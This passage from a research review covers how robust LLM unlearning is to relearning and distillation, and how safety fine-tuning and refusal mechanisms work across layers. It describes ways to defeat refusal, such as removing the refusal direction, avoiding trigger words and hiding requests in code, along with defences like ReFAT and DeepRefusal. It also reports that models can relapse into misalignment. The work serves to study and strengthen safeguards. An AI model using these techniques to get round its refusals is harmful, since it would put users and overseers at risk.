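| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

By itself, MCU made little difference here. With MLP Breaking, CIR accounted for most of the improvement and MCU added to it. The choice of directions to remove mattered. Removing the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones gave an accuracy of 37.6% after relearning, no better than with CIR alone.

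### Copying the outputs into a new model

At best, an output-loss method could make a model's outputs identical to those of a model that never learned the unwanted material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether that would be enough to remove the knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero.

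When fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division instead of Korean.

Models with near-identical outputs can therefore retain very different knowledge in their weights. Training the bilingual model to match the outputs required it only to stop using its knowledge of Korean, not to remove it. The new model never had that knowledge and could not learn it from the outputs it was trained to match.

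This suggests that developers can unlearn first, then train a new model to imitate the unlearned one, a process called distillation. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods and found that the distilled models relearned more slowly than the models they had copied. The result depends on how well the initial unlearning worked. On arithmetic, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted operations and only 62% on the others, and after distillation it was less robust than a method that had left 1.3% and 80%.

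Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random weights

A larger α destroys more of the old weights, which slows relearning but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as a model trained only on clean data and used 60–80% of the compute.

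The results were weaker for unlearning dangerous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B. Relearning slowed, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test dropped by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training did.

### Recovery within a run and recovery through training

These experiments test two different weaknesses. In the first, the unlearned model still computes the answer, or still can, and the knowledge can return without any change to the weights. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, recovered some lost answers by telling the model in the prompt to focus on certain keywords. This worked to some degree with all six unlearning methods they tried, including RMU. Later layers are directly involved in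 this failure because they either pass the answer on or block it.

In the second case, the model may compute nothing useful on the question, but its weights are close to ones that would, so a little training can restore the knowledge. Such recovery depends on how training changes the weights and is little evidence of what later layers do in a single run. The 48% recovery in Chen and colleagues' experiment is of this kind. It doesn't mean that later layers restored 48% of the private details, although the drift across layers occurred in the same model.

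Quantization is an intermediate case, since rounding the weights changes them without teaching the model anything. Suppose weights can only be multiples of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, rounding makes both values 0.3 and the change disappears. In Ranjan and colleagues' tests, using 4-bit weights raised the measure of unwanted content remaining after gradient ascent from 4.24 to 5.94, about the level of the unmodified model. With their own method, it rose from 1.24 to 2.44.

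A good depth score doesn't guarantee that an unlearned model will resist relearning. Lee, Kim and Jo report that their score stays stable when they fine-tune unlearned models on the unwanted facts, and suggest that developers could therefore skip some robustness tests. But they also note that a single pass of fine-tuning restores a model's ability to write the old answers.

### Evidence that would show removal

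In any test, the best comparison for an unlearned model is a model trained without the unwanted material. That model can still guess some answers and learn others, so successful unlearning doesn't require zero recovery.

If unlearning removed the fact, then within a single run the unlearned model's stream should be no more useful to the full model than the retrained model's stream. This should hold at every layer where the full and retrained models differ, at both the subject's tokens and the answer's. The unlearned model's stream should also still contain the information in the retrained model's stream, such as that the question asks for a city. If the full model writes nonsense when given the unlearned model's stream, unlearning has scrambled the content and may not have removed the fact.

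Under further training, the unlearned model should relearn no faster than the retrained one at any of several learning rates, and training on some of the facts should not bring back others. Lee, Foote and colleagues come closest to meeting this second condition with their distilled models, but only for Korean and arithmetic in small models. They didn't examine the residual stream, and Lee, Kim and Jo didn't include distillation into a new model among the methods they scored for depth.

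## How firmly does safety fine-tuning hold across depth?

Unlike unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a model, safety fine-tuning usually leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to use it, for example by refusing to explain how to make a weapon. How firmly this training holds depends partly on what later layers do when an attack or further training disturbs the signals that lead to a refusal.

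### Two accounts from 2024

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They concluded that the training bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text instead of removing it. Small shifts in the residual stream kept the neurons that promote such text from activating.

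Suppose a neuron writes to the residual stream only when its input is above zero, and certain prompts normally give it an input of 0.3. If fine-tuning shifts the stream so that this input falls by 0.4, to −0.1, the neuron writes nothing, although its own weights haven't changed. A later change that raises the input by 0.2 would switch it back on.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain et al., 2024) proposed that safety training moves unsafe inputs toward directions that a layer's weights ignore. For instance, a matrix that turns (x, y) into (2x, 0) ignores y. If training moves an unsafe input from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the output changes from (2, 0) to (0, 0).

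In both accounts, the old computation is still in the weights but no longer receives the input that triggers it. A modest change in the right place could therefore bring it back.

### What safety training changes at each layer

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built on both accounts in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse disguised harmful requests, which cut the average harmfulness of its answers from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each layer, they then found the matrix W and constant vector b for which Wh + b best predicts the fine-tuned model's stream from the original model's stream h. They split W − I, where I is the identity matrix, into independent directions to see how many the change involved.

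After supervised fine-tuning, one direction accounted for almost all of the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed to account for that much of the change peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. After DPO, the number kept rising through the last layer. In the later layers, the direction that accounted for the most change was by itself a good predictor of whether the model would refuse.

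The smaller directions responded to particular framings of a request, such as role play or a hypothetical story. In one example, the main direction at layer 14 contributed strongly to the refusal direction at layer 25, while the direction for hypothetical framing worked slightly against it. Safety training therefore changes several signals that later layers combine into a decision, in addition to shutting off an old signal. Pan and colleagues could reduce refusals by removing the words that triggered some of the smaller directions.

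The count of directions leaves out b, which contains any shift that is the same for every prompt, and it doesn't measure the size of the shifts it includes. Both limits matter for the bypass account, because a single direction in the early layers doesn't mean that training left those layers almost unchanged.

Part of the mechanism for refusing exists before any safety training. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found that three pretrained models already refused 16–48% of harmful requests in a test set. To find the MLP neurons responsible, they trained an on-off switch for each neuron, so that the selected neurons alone would produce refusals and the model without them would comply. This selected fewer than 1% of the neurons. With those neurons switched off, Llama-3-8B answered 91% of harmful requests, up from 48%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller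 effect.

When reduced to only the selected neurons, the model refused every harmful request in the test. This is weaker evidence, because a model with so few neurons might refuse harmless requests too.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using only harmful requests and safe responses as training data:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Successful jailbreaks | Score on MMLU |
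|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.3% | 54.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3% |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% |

The fully fine-tuned model scored 9.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped answering rather than forgotten the answers. Mou and colleagues saw it refuse many harmless requests.

They attribute LoRA's advantage to the directions it uses, which are mostly at right angles to the most important directions in the original weights. Jain and colleagues give a similar explanation, but theirs describes the path of unsafe inputs rather than the change in the weights. Small sets of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles by chance, so it is more informative that LoRA training on code or finance overlapped more with the original weights than safety training did.

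### How reasoning training disturbs refusal

Training on harmless material can weaken refusal. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

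To see what happened at each layer, the researchers compared the original model's activations at the end of a refusal and at the end of a compliant answer to the same request. The average difference gives a safety direction s of length 1 for each layer. They then measured the displacement

d = δ · s

where δ is the perturbation from the reasoning training. A negative d means that the stream moved away from refusal.

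In the 7B model, the displacement was negative at every layer from 15 to 19 and averaged −7.08. In the 3B model, it ranged from −1.00 to +0.69 over layers 20 to 26 and averaged −0.013. Zhu and colleagues describe the smaller model's shifts as partly cancelling.

That cancellation comes from averaging and isn't evidence that later layers absorbed the change. The perturbation at layer 26 already includes everything the lower layers added, so the displacements at different layers aren't separate contributions to a sum. Each layer also has its own safety direction. Above this block, the 3B model's displacement was between +2.1 and +3.2 for five layers, then turned negative and reached about −17 in the last two.

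The researchers report that prompts that shifted further away from refusal also had a larger increase in harmfulness, with correlations of 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. But they correlated the signed displacement with the change in harmfulness, and they don't make clear which harmfulness score they subtracted from the other. If they subtracted the old score from the new one, a positive correlation would mean that prompts that shifted further away from refusal had a smaller increase in harmfulness.

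Other evidence suggests that the change affected the model's decision to refuse, not its ability to recognize harm. A simple classifier trained on the activations could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests about 98% of the time. The model still refused most harmful requests, as one would expect if the shift moved only some prompts from a refusal basin into a compliance basin.

The combination of lower safety and preserved reasoning did not appear in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or the 14B version of Qwen2.5.

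Fine-tuning can also change the layer where researchers find the refusal direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports this in Llama-2-7B-chat after training on medical data. The researchers took the refusal direction from the model before this training and built it into the weights of the layer where they found refusal afterward. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. Later layers could evidently still use the old direction, even though the best layer for finding it had changed.

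### What happens when training can't move some layers

Zhu and colleagues then repeated the reasoning training with a penalty on displacement:

loss = ordinary loss + 0.5 · (average of d² over the chosen layers)

The table shows the effect of penalizing different layers. The last column gives the average displacement over layers 27 to 35 of the 3B model and layers 20 to 24 of the 7B model.

| Model | Layers penalized | Harmful requests fulfilled | Displacement in higher layers |
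|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 20.3% | −2.8 |
| 3B | 20–26 | 18.7% | −3.0 |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% | +0.2 |
| 7B | None | 25.3% | −15.9 |
| 7B | 15–19 | 11.3% | −0.1 |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% | −1.2 |

In the 7B model, stopping the shift in five middle layers also removed it from the next five. Those higher layers seem to have mostly passed on or enlarged a shift that began below them. In the 3B model, the higher layers shifted just as much when the layers below them did not shift, so their own new weights must have produced much of the change.

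The researchers call this compensation, though a change from −2.8 to −3.0 is closer to persistence. Compensation was clearer when they penalized only layers 20 and 21 of the 3B model, and the average displacement size in the next five layers became 2.8 times as large. This compensation came from training, which lowered the ordinary loss in another way, rather than from self-repair.

The last row of the table is hard to explain if displacement alone determines safety. Penalizing more layers of the 7B model left little displacement in most of them, yet the model fulfilled more harmful requests than it did with the narrower penalty. The average displacement in its final three layers was also about −104 both without a penalty and with the penalty that restored safety. Zhu and colleagues attribute large values in the final layers to the scale of the activations there.

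After training on the reasoning data, the 7B model wrote a long chain of thought before 60% of its answers to harmful requests. The penalty cut this to 18%. When the model did write one, it fulfilled the request about 40% of the time with or without the penalty, so most of its recovery came from writing them less often. With the penalty, the 3B model wrote a chain of thought every time but fulfilled only 10% of the requests, compared with 42% without the penalty.

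### Rebound over further training

Models often return quickly to their earlier behaviour when someone fine-tunes them again. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of this rebound. Let a be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, such as refusing a harmful request. In the simplest version of the theory, one step of supervised training changes a in proportion to

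a(1 − a) · (rebound + drive)

where

rebound = −a · C₊ + (1 − a) · C₋

C₊ measures how concentrated the model's aligned answers are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, which is 1 if the model always writes the same token and 0.1 if it is equally likely to write any of ten. C₋ is the same measure for misaligned answers. The drive is positive if the training data resemble the aligned answers more than the misaligned ones.

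Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, with C₋ = 0.1. If it nearly always refuses in the same words, C₊ might be 0.8, and the rebound is −0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.71. If its refusals vary and C₊ is 0.2, the rebound is −0.17. Training on unrelated data, where the drive is close to zero, should then erode the uniform refusals about four times as fast as the varied ones. For a model that is mostly misaligned, the rebound is usually positive and pushes it back toward good behaviour.

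Huang and colleagues tested these predictions in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained models to give safe answers and then trained them on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell to its starting level, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. Models trained on bad answers recovered just as quickly when retrained on good ones.

Almost any theory predicts that training on unsafe answers will reduce safety, so a test with ordinary instructions is more informative. Training on those instructions also eroded safety, and did so faster in models trained to refuse with a fixed template than in models trained on varied refusals.

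In a third stage, the researchers trained the models on the safe answers again, starting from checkpoints whose safety had returned to about its original level. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models became safe again. As in the unlearning experiments, models that behaved alike relearned at different speeds. The same happened with misalignment, so a model that no longer seems misaligned may become misaligned again after a few steps of bad training.

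Unlike self-repair, rebound takes many training steps, each of which changes the weights. The theory treats the model as a whole and doesn't predict which layers change. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so they describe their experiments only as consistent with the theory.

### Where a beneficial edit has to act

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, changed weights without any training to make models answer truthfully even when a prompt orders them to lie. They gave each model 25 general-knowledge questions, once with an order to answer falsely and once with an order to answer truthfully, and recorded how active each input to each weight matrix was. A weight scored highly if it was large and its input was much more active under the order to lie. They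 shrank the top-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix, deleted them or reversed their signs. In Llama-3.1-8B, truthful answers rose from 31.0% to 87.7% on one test.

When the same edit was applied to only some of the layers, editing the first 13 to 16 produced 95% of the full gain in versions of Llama, Phi and Qwen with 28 to 32 layers. Starting from the last layer and working down, it took 19 to 31 layers to get as much. Editing only layer 13 of Llama gave 46% of the full gain. The unedited layers above therefore largely carried the change through to the answer instead of absorbing it.

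In Phi-4-mini, editing only the first 26 layers gave 123% of the full edit's gain, so the edits to later layers removed about a fifth of that gain. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that an early edit changes the information later layers use to produce the model's decision, while a late edit has to reverse a decision already made. Alternatively, the late edits may have been too strong, since the researchers chose one strength for the whole model and kept it for this test.

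The weights that matter seem to act while the model reads the instruction, which supports the researchers' explanation. When the researchers instead selected weights by their activity during the answer, they got at most a fifth of the gain.

These results concern orders to lie, and refusal might depend on other layers. An earlier method that edits weights to make a model more creative worked mainly through the late layers. The edit against lying also made four of the models 8 to 29 percentage points less likely to write false statements for legitimate purposes such as fiction. Results were mixed when the conversation already contained a false answer, so the researchers suspect that their edit bypasses the ability to lie on command, much as DPO bypassed toxicity in GPT-2.

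### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Training against stitching partly taught the upper layers to restore a refusal from the base model's activations. Two other methods train models to refuse even after the refusal direction is removed. This direction is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already shown that removing it stops many chat models from refusing.

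Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that four kinds of jailbreak all moved the stream away from refusal along roughly this direction. When the researchers reset the stream's component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

Their method, ReFAT, removes the direction from every layer for a random share of the harmful training requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The direction can move as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It also trains on ordinary conversations without removing the direction. ReFAT adds little computation, with about 50% more forward passes than normal fine-tuning and no extra backward passes. An older method that searches for a new attack during training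 needs more than 2,500 forward passes for each one in normal fine-tuning.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the removal more random. Its method, DeepRefusal, computes one direction before training and keeps it fixed. At each step, it selects each layer with probability 0.5, then selects each token position within those layers with the same probability, and removes the direction at the selected positions, which are about a quarter of the total. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to refuse from there. Training takes about 45 minutes on one A100 processor.

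The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers when the researchers removed its refusal direction during testing.

| Method | Before training | After ordinary refusal training | After the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| DeepRefusal | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% |

Ordinary refusal training hardly helped. The two rows aren't comparable because the teams used different requests, different judges of harmfulness and slightly different ways of removing the direction. Even for the same model, the starting rates are very different.

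Xie, Zhang and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. In their set-up, the attack then succeeded 75.8% of the time, and they found the recomputed directions unstable. This casts some doubt on ReFAT's approach but doesn't test it directly, because ReFAT uses different data and removes a separate direction at each layer.

DeepRefusal supposedly teaches a model to rebuild its refusal mechanism, but the test removes the refusal direction at every layer. Later layers can't restore the signal along that direction, so the trained model must use others to refuse. In Llama-2-7B, removing the direction found before training never produced a harmful answer, but removing one computed for the trained model did so 36.9% of the time. At least part of the refusal signal had therefore moved to a new direction.

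The probability of removal during training matters a great deal. At 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 0.5, the attack on Llama-3-8B still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Such light removal may leave enough of the old signal for the model to refuse without learning another way. At 0.5, the attack succeeded only 3.3% of the time (0.2% in the main results), but the model also refused 28.5% of harmless requests, compared with 20.0% when the same training removed nothing. At a probability of 1, it refused 49.5%.

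Both methods have other weaknesses. ReFAT sometimes failed when an attack pushed the model into another language or slang, perhaps because the researchers had computed the refusal direction from standard English. Against one attack that hides requests in code, DeepRefusal reduced the success rate from 87.1% to 0.2% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% in Mistral-7B. Xie, Zhang and colleagues did not cover attacks that fine-tune the model.

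### Redundancy in refusal and in what refusal blocks

If a model can reach a refusal in several ways, an attacker has to disable all of them. Llama-2-7B kept refusing when researchers replaced any four consecutive layers with the base model's layers, and DeepRefusal shows that training can add such redundancy. But the ways must not share a weak point. If three of them each failed independently half of the time, all three would fail only an eighth of the time, but an attack that hides a request's harmful purpose from the lower layers could disable all three at once.

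Yu, Huang and colleagues found signs of redundancy when they repeated their search on a single checkpoint of Llama-3-8B. Each search found a set of neurons that could produce refusals by itself, yet the average overlap between sets was only 0.26, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. At that overlap, two sets of 100 neurons would share about 41. This doesn't prove that the sets compensate for each other in normal use. In the base models, removing a single set almost eliminated refusals, so any other sets didn't make up for the loss. The shared neurons may be essential to every set.

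Redundancy can also preserve behaviour that safety training was meant to suppress. If training blocks only the usual route to a harmful answer, other routes may remain, and so may the blocked computation itself. Huang and colleagues observed a fast relapse into misalignment, which shows that a model can behave well while still being strongly disposed to misbehave.

Safety training can in principle give a model redundant ways to refuse without adding redundancy to the behaviour being blocked. ReFAT and DeepRefusal aim for this by rewarding new ways to refuse but not new ways to comply. Neither method tries to remove the harmful capability, so their protection should be strongest against attacks that disturb activations while the weights stay fixed. Further fine-tuning is a harder test, because it could weaken all the ways of refusing at once and leave the capability intact.
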